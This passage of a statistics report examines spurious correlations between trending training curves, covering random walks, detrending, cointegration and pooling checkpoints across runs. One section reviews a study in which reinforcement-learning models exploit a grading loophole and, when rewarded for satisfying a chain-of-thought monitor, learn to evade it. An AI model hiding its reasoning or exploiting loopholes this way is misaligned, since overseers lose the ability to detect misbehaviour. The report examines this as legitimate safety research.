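He made independent walks by drawing playing cards from shuffled packs. *Understanding nonsense correlation between (independent) random walks in finite samples* (Hassler and Hosseinkouchack, 2021) recounts that correlations between ten-value stretches of these walks varied far more than correlations between series of purely random numbers.

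Each step in a random walk has a permanent effect. If the third step is +2, every later value is 2 higher than it would otherwise have been. A walk therefore tends to spend long stretches above or below its average, and if two walks happen to do so at the same time, their correlation is large. Hassler and Hosseinkouchack calculated that, over 25 steps, two independent walks have an 85% probability of at least one spell of four or more steps in which they keep moving either in the same direction or in opposite directions. They offer these spells as the explanation for nonsense correlation in short series. That seems incomplete, because the individual steps have exactly the same spells and hardly correlate. The spells matter in the walks because the changes during a spell carry over into all later values.

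The problem became famous in economics half a century after Yule. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, ran 100 simulations. In each one they generated two independent random walks of 50 values, fitted a straight line predicting one from the other, and divided the slope by its standard error. For unrelated data the size of this ratio should average about 0.8, and values above 2 are significant at the 5% level. The actual average was 4.5, and about three quarters of the pairs appeared significantly related. They calculated that the threshold should have been 11.2 instead of 2. With five unrelated walks as predictors, the share of significant regressions rose to 96%, and the average R², adjusted for the number of predictors, was 0.59.

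Granger and Newbold also described a warning sign. The residuals $e_t$ are the gaps between the actual values and the fitted line, and the Durbin–Watson statistic measures how much they change from one time point to the next:

$$d = \frac{\sum (e_t-e_{t-1})^2}{\sum e_t^2}$$

The Durbin–Watson statistic $d$ is close to 2 when each residual is unrelated to the one before, and close to 0 when neighbouring residuals are nearly equal. It averaged 0.32 for the pairs of random walks. Granger and Newbold wrote that published equations with an R² of 0.997 and a $d$ of 0.53 were easy to find. They concluded that a low $d$ means the equation is wrong, however high the R².

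The invented series have an R² of 0.93 and a $d$ of about 0.75. The residual is positive at the first checkpoint, negative at the next four and positive at the last three. Readability rises mostly early, while the task score rises slowly at first and is still rising when readability levels off. With eight points, $d$ is only a rough guide, but the pattern would be obvious in a plot of the residuals.

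### Why more checkpoints don't help

Unlike most statistical accidents, correlation between unrelated rising curves becomes more common with more data. Phillips (1986), in *Understanding spurious regressions in econometrics*, proved that for unrelated series like random walks, the usual test statistics grow without limit as the series get longer.

This happens because $r$ doesn't shrink as the walks get longer. A long random walk, scaled down to the length and height of a short one, behaves statistically like the short one. The correlation between two walks therefore has about the same distribution at any length, and *Asymptotics of Yule's nonsense correlation for Ornstein-Uhlenbeck paths* (2021) extends this result to any pair of processes with this scaling property. In Hassler and Hosseinkouchack's simulations, the average absolute value of $r$ was 0.42 for walks of both 25 and 400 steps.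 An $r$ of 0.42 gives a $t$ of 3.2 with 50 points and 14.6 with 1,000, so the same chance correlation looks far more certain in the longer record.

In 2017 Ernst and colleagues calculated how widely these correlations vary. For the continuous version of two independent random walks, the variance of $r$ is about 0.24, so the standard deviation is almost 0.5. When they simulated walks of 10,000 steps, the middle 95% of the correlations ran from −0.83 to 0.83. For a run with 154 checkpoints, the number in the Pythia suite, a correlation only has to be beyond ±0.16 to count as significant under the ordinary test.

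A series doesn't have to wander as freely as a random walk to mislead the test. A stationary series has a mean and variance that don't change over time, but neighbouring values can still be alike. Suppose each value keeps a fraction $\phi$ of the previous value's distance from the mean and adds fresh noise. For two unrelated series of this kind, Granger and Newbold give a formula from the statistician Maurice Kendall:

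$$\mathrm{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\phi^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

With $\phi = 0.8$ the second fraction is 4.6, so 50 checkpoints give about as much information as 11 independent observations. The true spread of $r$ is about 2.1 times what the test assumes, so the test gives a false positive about 36% of the time instead of 5%. With $\phi = 0.9$ and 20 values, two unrelated series have an average R² of 0.47.

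Granger, Hyung and Jeon, in *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, found false relationships of this kind whatever the length of the series. More data doesn't make the problem worse with stationary series, because the correlation shrinks towards zero as the series grow. Ernst and Huang (2025), in *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation*, describe how the correlation's distribution approaches a normal distribution. The test is wrong only in the number of independent observations it assumes.

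### Ranks and shuffled time points

Rank correlations are popular for training curves because they don't require a linear relationship. They depend only on the order of a random walk's values, not on how far it has moved, but that may not be enough to prevent nonsense correlation.

Xie and Zhu (November 2026) proved in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* that Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau do not converge to zero as the walks get longer. Tau is the share of pairs of time points between which both series moved in the same direction, minus the share between which they moved in opposite directions. The variance of rho approaches 0.222 and that of tau approaches 0.108, compared with 0.241 for Pearson's $r$.

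Tau's large apparent advantage over the other two coefficients is mostly a difference of scale. Tau tends to give smaller numbers than rho for the same data, and even for independent observations its variance is less than half of rho's. In Xie and Zhu's simulations with 2,000 time points, standard tests at the 5% level found a relationship in 94 to 95% of the pairs of independent walks with either coefficient.

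Xie and Zhu also estimated a threshold that works for random walks. To keep false positives at 5%, the absolute value of rho must exceed about 0.81, whereas the standard threshold for 2,000 points is 0.044. A threshold this high can miss real connections. They describe two walks where each step of the second is calculated from the square of the matching step of the first. With very long series, the corrected test detects this connection only 5% of the time, the same rate as for unconnected walks.

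Another common approach is to estimate the significance threshold from the data. The researcher leaves one series alone, shuffles the time points of the other many times, and counts how often a shuffled version gives a correlation as large as the real one. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) tested this with distance correlation, a measure designed to detect any kind of dependence. With independent walks of 100 values, the shuffling test gave a false positive in 94% of 300 trials, and with 500 or 2,000 values it did so in all 300. When applied to the individual steps of the walks, the same test gave false positives about 5% of the time, as intended.

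Shuffling a random walk replaces its drift with random jumps, so the shuffled copies rarely correlate strongly with a smooth series. The test therefore detects only that the original series is smoother than its shuffled copies, which the researcher already knew.

The same problem appears on a small scale in the invented series. Eight checkpoints have 40,320 possible orders, and only one of them gives a rho of 1. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in most of the other orders the model repeatedly loses and regains the skill between checkpoints, which would hardly ever happen in training. Xie and Zhu show that resampling individual time points, as the ordinary bootstrap does, fails in a similar way. Exchanging whole runs avoids this particular problem, because each run keeps its own order.

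### Chance drift or a shared trend

The random walks in these results have no preferred direction. Two independent walks are as likely to have a correlation of −0.8 as of 0.8, and the correlation between aSecond pair will have the opposite sign from the first half the time. Ernst and colleagues call such correlations "volatile" and distinguish them from correlations that arise because two series both depend on a third.

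Training curves have a preferred direction. A simple model of them gives each series a straight-line trend plus its own noise:

$$x_t = a + bt + u_t, \qquad y_t = c + dt + v_t$$

The noise terms $u_t$ and $v_t$ have nothing to do with each other, so time is the only link between the series. ($d$ here is a slope, not the Durbin–Watson statistic.) If the trend accounts for a share $T_x$ of the variance of the first series and $T_y$ of the second, and both trends point upwards, the correlation is roughly

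$$r \approx \sqrt{T_x\,T_y}$$

In the invented series, a straight line accounts for 96% of the variance in readability and 97% of the variance in the task score. The formula gives a correlation of 0.97, and the actual correlation is 0.96. Two curves with these trends and unrelated noise would correlate about as strongly, so the correlation of 0.96 adds nothing to the observation that both series went up. This isn't evidence against a link, since a representation that produced the skill would also give the task score a trend.

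A shared trend describes most training curves better than random walks do, because random walks would not rise consistently or change at consistent times across runs. Readability and accuracy usually start near chance and end well above it in run after run. In the repeated Pythia runs, most measures began to change at about the same point in training and settled at about the same later point.

Phillips writes in *Challenges of Trending Time Series Econometrics* that theory offers economists little guidance on where trends come from and even less on how to model them. Researchers who study training know the source of their trends, because training is designed to reduce the loss. But they don't know what shape the trend should have, and the straight line above was chosen only for convenience.

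Real curves probably also contain some drift. Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the previous one, so a run that gets ahead of the usual curve may stay ahead for some time.

The R² of 0.82 to 0.90 in Jin and Rinard's robot study corresponds to an $r$ of 0.91 to 0.95. Most pairs of random walks have correlations between −0.83 and 0.83, so chance drift alone would seldom produce values this high. But two series that rise reliably will often have a correlation above 0.83 even if they are unrelated. Passing that threshold therefore rules out only chance drift, which is a less likely explanation than both series rising reliably.

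Repeating the run has the same limitation. It can reveal correlations caused by chance drift, because these would sometimes be negative, but not those caused by a shared trend, which recurs in every run.

### McCallum's objection

Not every economist thought that nonsense correlation deserved its reputation. McCallum (2010), in *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, argued that it comes from fitting the wrong equation, and that anyone with basic training would notice. When he simulated pairs of independent random walks of 50 values, the Durbin–Watson statistic was below 1 in 99.5% of the regressions. With longer walks it was below 1 in all of them. A conscientious researcher would not stop there, he wrote, but would refit the line with an allowance for errors that carry over:

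$$e_t = \rho\, e_{t-1} + a_t$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of each error that persists into the next time point, and $a_t$ is fresh noise. In effect, the researcher now predicts $y_t - \rho y_{t-1}$ from $x_t - \rho x_{t-1}$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, this is almost the same as comparing the changes in the two series instead of their levels, which is also what Granger and Newbold recommended. The correction removes most of the false positives in McCallum's simulations:

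| Length of the walks | False positives, ordinary regression | False positives, corrected regression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 76.8% | 6.6% |
| 250 | 85.3% | 5.7% |
| 500 | 89.0% | 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 92.7% | 5.3% |

It worked about as well for stationary series with $\phi = 0.8$. For random walks whose steps partly cancel the steps before them, the false positive rate was still 13% to 17%. Adding a term for this pattern lowered the rate to 5% for walks of 1,000 values, but only to 13.5% for walks of 50.

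Granger and Newbold would have agreed with much of this, since they too had called such equations "mis-specified". They complained that economists kept publishing the results even though textbooks already warned against the practice. So the disagreement is mostly about how careful researchers are. McCallum's safeguard works only if researchers look at the residuals, which they don't do when they calculate only a correlation coefficient.

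McCallum's remedy also suits economic data better than training curves. Even with 50 values it leaves too many false positives, and eight checkpoints are far too few to estimate a slope, an intercept and $\rho$ precisely. More importantly, he simulated independent series and assumes that the equation contains the right variables. He calls omitted variables an "important but distinct matter", but in a study of training they are the main problem, because overall progress affects both series and usually isn't in the equation.

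The Durbin–Watson statistic may not reveal a shared trend. Suppose both series follow straight lines with independent noise around them. Regressing one on the other removes nearly all of the trend and leaves mostly noise in the residuals. The statistic is then close to 2 and the regression looks sound, although only time connects the two series. The five-checkpoint example from the start of the report is an extreme case because overall progress alone could have produced its correlation of exactly 1, and there were no residuals to inspect. The eight-checkpoint series have a low Durbin–Watson statistic only because their curves bend in different places.

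McCallum is right about random walks, and his check is easy enough that researchers should always run it. A low Durbin–Watson statistic is a good reason to distrust a correlation between two training curves, but the correlation can still be spurious when the statistic is near 2.

### A study of reasoning monitors

Correlations between training curves are still common in research. Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can have a second model, a monitor, check this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, studied what makes such monitoring succeed or fail.

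They trained models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a loophole. In the mathematics task, for example, the automatic checker accepted any negative number as a correct answer. Throughout training, they tracked how often the monitor correctly judged whether the model was using the loophole. They also estimated the mutual information between the reasoning and the answer by comparing an answer's probability after its own reasoning with its average probability after the reasoning from all attempts at the same problem. The estimate is high when the reasoning is informative about the answer.

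Some runs also rewarded the model for convincing the monitor that it was behaving. In these runs, mutual information and monitor accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.93 on a programming task, 0.87 on the mathematics task, and −0.10 on a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language. When Anwar and colleagues added a reward for mutual information itself, the programming and mathematics correlations fell to 0.35 and 0.04.

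The paper presents these numbers only as a description of how the two series move together, without significance tests. It attributes the joint fall to a common cause, the model learning to evade the monitor. The main argument for the new reward comes from comparing runs with and without it. Among runs in which the model was rewarded for satisfying the monitor, adding the new reward raised final monitor accuracy from 28% to 89% on the programming task and from 6% to 94% on the mathematics task. A trend that all runs share can't account for these differences.

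The correlations are harder to interpret, partly because Anwar and colleagues first smoothed each series with a factor of 0.2. If this is the weight on the newest value, as is usual, each smoothed value is one fifth new measurement and four fifths previous smoothed value. Smoothing pure noise this way produces a stationary series with $\phi = 0.8$, the case in which the ordinary test gives false positives 36% of the time.

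Each series was then averaged over three seeds. Averaging reduces the variation specific to each run and keeps what the runs share, including the trend. Suppose the trend accounts for half of the variance of each series within a run, and the rest is independent noise. Two series that share only the trend then have a correlation of about 0.5. After averaging over three runs, the noise variance falls to a third of its original value, so the trend accounts for three quarters of the total and the correlation rises to about 0.75, even though the relationship between the series hasn't changed.

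Anwar and colleagues write that Spearman's coefficient captures joint movement "without assuming linearity or stationarity". This is correct when the coefficient is used only as a description, since anyone can calculate it for any two series. But Xie and Zhu's results show that stationarity matters a great deal when a high value is treated as evidence of a connection.

Their second measure is less affected by a slow trend over the whole run. They calculated Pearson's $r$ within a moving window of 50 evaluations, or about 500 training steps, and averaged the results. In the runs with the monitor reward, this gave a correlation of 0.84 for programming and 0.48 for mathematics. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the drop in mathematics from 0.87 on the first measure to 0.48 on the second suggests that much of the agreement there came from the long decline. The programming correlation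 remained high, but each window there covers more than a third of the series and can still contain much of the trend.

They interpret the lower correlations under the mutual-information reward as a sign that it breaks the link between being monitored and hiding one's reasoning. It may well do that, but it also kept monitor accuracy high, so accuracy had no large fall for the other series to match. That alone would weaken the correlation, as it does when a probe has reached its ceiling.

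The final results on the programming task are more informative than any of the correlations. Models trained only on the task reward finished with a mutual information of 0.002 and a monitor accuracy of 92%. Models also rewarded for satisfying the monitor finished at 0.004 and 28%. Mutual information and monitor accuracy had fallen together in the second group of runs, with a correlation of 0.93, yet the two groups finished with almost the same mutual information and a 64-point difference in accuracy.

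## Removing the shared trend

The invented readability and task-score series have a correlation of 0.96, but any two series with equally strong upward trends would have about the same correlation. Checking whether they still correlate without the trend is more informative. Researchers can remove the trend by using the changes between checkpoints, subtracting a fitted curve, or comparing checkpoints that have the same loss.

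### Changes between checkpoints

The first difference of a series is its change from one checkpoint to the next:

$$\Delta x_t = x_t - x_{t-1}$$

Granger and Newbold recommended taking first differences of economic data. If a series is a straight line plus noise, $x_t = a + bt + u_t$, its first difference is $b + (u_t - u_{t-1})$. The trend becomes the constant $b$, which doesn't affect correlations. If the series is a random walk, its first difference is the latest random step.

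| Between checkpoints | Change in readability (points) | Change in task score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 and 5 | 6 | 9 |
| 5 and 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 and 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 7 and 8 | 2 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns of changes is 0.03. Readability rises most near the start of training, while the task score rises most in the middle.

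The two may still be related. Even if the seven pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about −0.74 to 0.77.

Differencing also magnifies measurement error, because each change contains the errors of two checkpoints. Suppose the invented values are the true ones and a researcher estimates each from a fresh set of 300 questions. The errors are small compared with the rise over the whole run, so a perfect correlation between the levels would be measured as about 0.97. But roughly two thirds of the variance in the changes would be error, so a perfect correlation between the true changes would be measured as about 0.35. Using the same questions at every checkpoint reduces the error. Comparing checkpoints that are further apart also helps, because the real change is usually larger. Errors that the two measurements share are harder to correct. Li and Ni give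 an artificial example in which noise shared within a run causes a bias that no correction for reliability can remove.

First differences can also miss a delayed effect. If we pair each change in readability with the change in the task score two checkpoints later, the correlation is 0.97. We would expect this if an improved representation took two checkpoints to improve the skill. The correlation is weak evidence for such a delay, since only five pairs remain and two curves that each rise and then fall will often line up once one is shifted. But it does mean the correlation of 0.03 can't rule out a link.

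The opposite error occurs when the shared trend is curved. Suppose readability gains 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 points while the task score gains 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5, only because all learning slows as training goes on. These changes have a correlation of exactly 1. Tapia Granados and Ionides (2025) point out in *Income, health, and spurious cointegration* that repeated differencing never makes a series with an exponential trend stationary.

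Unevenly spaced checkpoints cause a similar problem. Both series have more time to change over a long interval than a short one, so differences in interval length alone can make their changes correlate. This is a concern with Pythia's early checkpoints. Researchers should calculate changes over equal stretches of training.

### Subtracting a fitted trend

Another approach is to fit a trend to each series and correlate the residuals. With $g(t)$ for the shape of the trend, the equations are

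$$x_t = a + b\,g(t) + u_t, \qquad y_t = c + d\,g(t) + v_t$$

A linear trend uses $g(t) = t$ and a logarithmic one uses $g(t) = \log t$. A quadratic trend has two terms, $t$ and $t^2$. When there is only one term, the correlation of the residuals follows from three ordinary correlations:

$$r_{xy\cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

This is called a partial correlation. In the invented series, checkpoint number has a correlation of 0.980 with readability and 0.986 with the task score. The product of these is 0.966, slightly more than the 0.963 between readability and the task score, so the partial correlation is slightly negative. Other trend shapes give very different answers:

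| Trend removed from both series | Correlation of the residuals |
|---|---|
| None | 0.96 |
| Linear | −0.09 |
| Quadratic | 0.77 |
| Logarithmic | 0.90 |

The logarithmic result is the most misleading. A logarithmic curve rises quickly and then flattens, but the task score starts slowly, so the curve accounts for only 84% of the score's variance, compared with 97% for a straight line. Both series start above their fitted curves, drop below them and finish above them again. Most of the 0.90 correlation comes from this shared misfit, which is part of the trend the researcher meant to remove.

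The quadratic curve fits readability to within 0.9 percentage points at every checkpoint. That is less than the sampling error of a 300-question test, so the correlation of 0.77 depends on differences too small to measure. The linear result isn't clearly right either, because a straight line leaves an obvious hump in the readability residuals. Eight checkpoints are too few to determine which shape is correct. Researchers should choose the shape before they see the correlation, or report the results for several shapes.

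Wu, You and Zou (2016), in *On spurious regressions with trending variables*, tested how well a trend term works when it matches the shape of the real trend. They simulated pairs of unrelated series of 50 values, each with a linear upward trend and independent noise. An ordinary regression showed a significant relationship in every pair. Adding time as a predictor, which gives the same slope as removing a linear trend from both series, reduced the false positives to about 5%, the intended rate.

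The trend term was not enough when the noise carried over strongly from one value to the next. With 100 values and $\phi = 0.9$, more than 40% of the results were still false positives. Wu and colleagues also had to correct for the carried-over noise, much as McCallum had suggested, to bring the rate down to about 6%. When a trend changed slope partway through, they included the change in the regression. Their simulations assumed the researcher knew when the slope changed. People who study training often know this, because the learning-rate schedule and changes in the data are usually recorded.

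Subtracting a moving average avoids having to choose a formula for the trend, but it can create patterns of its own. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) tests whether random fluctuations in the loss on individual images were independent from one epoch (one pass through the training data) to the next. After subtracting a five-epoch moving average, the correlation was −0.298 between neighbouring epochs and −0.348 between epochs two apart. The researchers calculated that pure noise would give −0.30 and −0.35 after the same subtraction, so these correlations were not the strong evidence against independence they first appeared to be. Subtracting a straight line instead gave correlations of −0.025 and −0.023. Putting simulated noise through the same procedure takes little computation and can catch this kind of mistake.

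### Holding the loss fixed

Training step is only a rough measure of how much a model has learned. Loss is a more direct measure, and a researcher can use it in place of $g(t)$ in the partial correlation formula. The result then shows whether, among checkpoints with the same loss, those with higher readability have higher task scores. The weak-to-strong study by Yao and colleagues does not make this comparison, which would also require the correlation between the probe and the loss.

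The partial correlation can be very sensitive to how closely loss follows the other two series. In the invented series, it is 0.08 if loss has a correlation of −0.98 with both readability and the task score, but 0.62 if both correlations are −0.95. A noisy estimate of the loss could easily make that much difference, and would leave some of the shared progress in the residuals.

A more serious problem is that loss may lie on the causal path from the representation to the skill. If the representation helps the model predict text, it lowers the loss, and holding the loss fixed removes part of the effect the researcher is looking for. In the extreme case, the loss is measured on the task's own answers, so checkpoints with the same loss have nearly the same task score, which leaves almost nothing for readability to explain. Loss on unrelated text is a safer choice, though a generally useful representation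 could lower that too.

Holding loss fixed can even create a correlation. Suppose two unrelated improvements both lower the loss. Among checkpoints with equal loss, those that are ahead on one improvement must be behind on the other, so the two will be negatively correlated. For these reasons, a correlation that disappears when loss is held fixed is hard to interpret. One that remains is more informative, but the two quantities may still share some other cause.

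Each control also removes a degree of freedom, which matters when there are few checkpoints. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) examines how strongly small disturbances during training affect what the model learns afterwards. A score for the model's sensitivity had a correlation of 0.640 with the final effect of the disturbance, but the learning rate alone had a correlation of 0.984. After controlling for the learning rate and the size of the weight updates, the sensitivity score still had a partial correlation of 0.692 with the growth of the disturbance. With only ten checkpoints and two controls, a partial correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and even this threshold assumes that the checkpoints are independent. The result is therefore compatible with anything from almost no link to a strong one.

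Studies with more checkpoints can control for more variables. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses 148 checkpoints to compare two measurements of circuit pairs. It ranks the values of each measurement, regresses both sets of ranks on loss, training step and several other quantities, and correlates the residuals. The paper describes its intervals as showing stability within the observed run, which seems right because it studies a single trajectory.

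A stricter version tests the remaining information on runs left out of the fitting. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) takes descriptors of a network's internal state and removes whatever conventional measurements can predict. The remainder still helped predict how far a checkpoint's later response would depart from its run's average, with a correlation of 0.33 to 0.46 in the left-out runs. Overfitting to a few checkpoints is unlikely to explain this result.

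### Cointegration

Differencing discards information about levels. According to Tapia Granados and Ionides, economists found this frustrating, and in 1981 Granger introduced cointegration as a way to identify real long-run relationships between trending series. Petrol prices in two towns may both wander like random walks while the gap between them stays close to its usual size. More formally, $x_t$ and $y_t$ are cointegrated if each is nonstationary but has stationary first differences, and some number $\beta$ makes the combination

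$$z_t = y_t - \beta x_t$$

stationary. An error-correction model describes how the series return to their usual relationship:

$$\Delta y_t = c + \gamma\,\Delta x_t - \alpha z_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $\gamma$ is the immediate effect of a change in $x$, and $\alpha$ is the share of any gap that closes at the next step. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and one town's price is 10 cents higher than usual relative to the other's, the gap shrinks by 2 cents, other things being equal. For training curves, this would mean that whenever the task score rose above the level implied by readability, it tended to fall back towards it.

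The usual tests first check whether each series has a unit root, meaning that shocks to it are permanent, as in a random walk. The Dickey–Fuller test does this by regressing each change in the series on the previous level. A clearly negative slope is evidence against a unit root because it suggests that the series returns to a fixed level. The Engle–Granger test for cointegration then regresses one series on the other and checks the residuals for a unit root in the same way.

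Training curves don't suit these tests. Accuracy can't go below 0 or above 1, whereas the variance of a random walk grows without limit. A curve that levels off can also look as if it is returning to a fixed level. In the invented series, readability and the task score are both learning curves that bend at different times, but the Dickey–Fuller test, with an intercept in the regression, gives them different classifications. The statistic for readability is −4.9, below the threshold of roughly −3.4 for such a short series, so readability is classified as stationary even though it rises from 0.55 to 0.92. The statistic for the task score is 0.1, so a random walk can't be ruled out.

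Tapia Granados and Ionides trace the underlying problem to unit-root tests, which don't allow for a smooth, curved trend and so can't distinguish one from random drift. They tested Italian life expectancy for cointegration with series that could have nothing to do with it. Johansen's test, a standard one, found cointegration with births in Iceland and with Amazon's share price, for which they had relabelled daily values from 1997 and 1998 as annual values starting in 1860. It also found cointegration with computer-generated random walks with a steady upward drift in a large majority of trials. They cite warnings about spurious cointegration going back to 1990, including a proof by Gonzalo and Lee that Johansen's test will almost always find it in some common situations if the series are long enough.

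Short series make the tests even less reliable. *Cointegration in large VARs* (2020) cites simulations in which Johansen's test, given five unrelated series of 30 values, found cointegration 20% of the time instead of 5%. Onatski and Wang's *Alternative asymptotics for cointegration tests in large VARs* (2016) explained such errors mathematically for cases where the number of series is large relative to the number of observations. One representation and one task give only two series, which is easier, but adding several candidate representations would soon recreate the problem. Newer tests also need long series. The test in *Cointegration by Parts* (2026) is almost exactly calibrated with 350 or 600 observations, but it finds cointegration too often with 90.

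Differencing the data before testing for cointegration doesn't help. *Why Bahar and Hausmann Tell Us Nothing About Venezuelan Migration Flows* (2025) criticises a study that applied the Engle–Granger test to differenced series. The paper proves that, with enough data, this procedure is almost certain to find cointegration between unrelated random walks. Differencing makes the series stationary, so the residuals pass the test whether or not the series are related.

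Even a correct finding of cointegration would not establish that an internal computation drives a capability, because overall training progress could make the two series move together. In most checkpoint studies, cointegration tests add complexity but little evidence.

### Gradient dispersion in 90 fine-tuning runs

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of removing the trend in *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?* They studied fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a particular task. During fine-tuning, accuracy on the training examples often keeps rising after accuracy on held-out examples has levelled off. They suggested that a model first learns patterns shared by many examples, which also help with new ones, and later learns the peculiarities of individual examples.

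Their internal measure was the dispersion of gradients. The gradient for a training example shows how a small change in each weight would affect the loss on that example. For each of 128 examples, they took the sizes of the gradient over a chosen set of weights and divided them by their total. This gave a list of shares $q_i$, showing which weights mattered most for example $i$. With $\bar q$ for the average list and $N$ for the number of examples, dispersion is

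$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert q_i - \bar q\rVert^2$$

With two weights and two examples, $D$ is 0 if both examples have shares (0.5, 0.5), and 0.5 if one has (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). Dispersion therefore rises when different examples depend on different weights. It doesn't measure what information the activations contain, so we can't infer from the study whether any representation is present or used.

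The study fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination. Each of the 90 runs lasted ten epochs and had about 20 checkpoints. The study correlated dispersion with the accuracy gap within each run, then averaged the correlations and counted how many were positive.

| Comparison | Average correlation | Positive runs out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.841 | 90 |
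| After removing a linear trend | 0.772 | 89 |
| After removing a quadratic trend | 0.468 | 82 |
| After removing a logarithmic trend | 0.435 | 79 |
| Changes over one epoch | 0.587 | 85 |

Removing a linear trend barely changes the correlation, but removing a logarithmic trend or the more flexible quadratic trend reduces it by almost half. Readers who saw only the linear result would be too confident in the link. The correlation is still positive in most runs under every method, which is much better evidence for the link than the original correlation of 0.841.

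Other choices make the results easier to trust. Li and colleagues counted runs instead of treating checkpoints as independent observations, and they measured changes over equal intervals. They chose which layers to monitor by finding the strongest correlation on one task, but did so in separate runs. When they left that task out of the main results, the correlation was still positive in all 75 remaining runs. They also reported that the link was weak for one model on a grammar task, where the correlation of one-epoch changes averaged only 0.11 and was positive in three of five runs.

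A separate experiment with artificial data compared dispersion with the gap in loss instead of the gap in accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.830 and was positive in all 15 runs. After a linear trend was removed, it averaged −0.145 and was positive in only six. A shared trend can therefore account for almost all of a strong correlation, even one that appears in every run.

Without an intervention, the language results would show that the accuracy gap tends to widen faster than its trend when dispersion rises faster than its own. This could be useful for monitoring, because measuring dispersion requires only training data, but it would not show that dispersion widens the gap. Both could change because the model is fitting its training examples more closely, and removing a smooth trend in time doesn't remove every burst of fitting.

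Li and colleagues did intervene, though in the artificial setting, using an image network called ResMLP-24. Each artificial example combined features shared with other examples and features unique to itself. During training, they moved the size of each example's gradient towards the average for its batch while keeping the direction of each weight's change:

$$\tilde g_i = s_i \odot \big((1-\alpha)\,|g_i| + \alpha\,\bar a\big)$$

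Here $s_i$ holds the signs of the gradient, $\bar a$ is the average gradient size for each weight, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. At $\alpha = 0$ training is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ every example has the same gradient sizes. Four copies of the network started from the same saved state with different values of $\alpha$, so a difference between the copies can't come from earlier training.

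At full strength, the intervention changed the gap by a median of −0.5 percentage points when it began at the start of training, −3.7 at 50% training accuracy, −7.3 at 75%, −11.8 at 87.5% and −4.9 at 93.75%. This broadly fits the paper's account, in which differences between examples matter more later in training. At half strength, however, the median change never exceeded about 1.5 points.

The explanation for the smaller gap is less clear. In five repeated runs that began the intervention at 75%, training accuracy fell by 5.4 points and held-out accuracy by 1.0, so the gap narrowed mainly because the network learned its training examples less well. A lower learning rate might do the same. By the end, dispersion $D$ was lower in 51 of 60 comparisons, but the version of $D$ that keeps the overall size of the gradients was higher in 56. The weaker fit could have caused the fall in $D$, rather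 than the reverse. The experiment is good evidence that changing gradients late in training can reduce the gap, but weaker evidence that dispersion caused the gap, especially in the 90 language runs.

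## Comparing repeated training runs

As the artificial-data experiment on gradient dispersion showed, a correlation can appear in every run just because the runs share a trend. But the runs also differ from one another. If a representation contributes to a skill, runs in which it forms late should tend to acquire the skill late, which a shared trend alone gives no reason to expect.

### Why the run is the unit of evidence

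Neuroscientists face the same problem with successive measurements from one recording as AI researchers do with successive checkpoints. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes an experiment in which a mouse sees images on its left or right, with one side more likely for about 100 trials at a time. If the electrode drifts away from a neuron after the first 100 trials, and most images in those trials were on the left, standard statistics will show a strong link between the neuron and the left side. This happens because they count the 100 trials as separate evidence, when all of them reflect a single coincidence.

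Pooling checkpoints from several runs repeats this mistake on a larger scale. Suppose a researcher trains ten models, saves 154 checkpoints from each, subtracts the average curve from both series and correlates the 1,540 pairs that remain. Some runs will be ahead of the average for most of training. Let $\rho_x$ be the share of the remaining variance in readability that comes from such lasting differences between runs, and $\rho_y$ the same share for the task score. With $n$ runs and $m$ checkpoints per run, the pooled data are worth about

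$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

independent observations. If both shares are 0.8, the 1,540 pairs are worth 15.6. With only eight checkpoints per run they would be worth 14.6, so the other 146 checkpoints per run add the equivalent of one observation. Ten more runs would double the total. The standard test assumes 1,540 observations and would find a significant correlation between unrelated series about 84% of the time.

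Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, pooled checkpoints from two reinforcement-learning runs, one starting from a base language model with 3 billion parameters and the other from a version already trained to follow instructions. At the start and at three later checkpoints, they counted the tasks, out of six, on which the model's answer depended on its written reasoning but not on a misleading hint in the question. They also measured how much irrelevant numbers in mathematics problems reduced the model's accuracy. The statistical problem is the same here, although neither series measures an internal representation.

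In the first run, the count started at 0 and was then 1, 0 and 2. In the second, it started at 1 and rose to 2, 3 and 4. Fu and colleagues converted both measures into changes since the start of each run, pooled them and found a correlation of −0.68. The p-value, which is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures are unrelated, was 0.065. They called this "marginally significant" and described the trend across the two runs as "robust evidence" of a tight link.

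The p-value of 0.065 matches a standard test on eight points, so the calculation evidently included the two starting checkpoints, where both changes are zero by definition. With only the six later checkpoints, a correlation of the same size would have a p-value of 0.14. Even that test treats the checkpoints as independent, when they amount to two observations, one from each run, and the runs began with different models.

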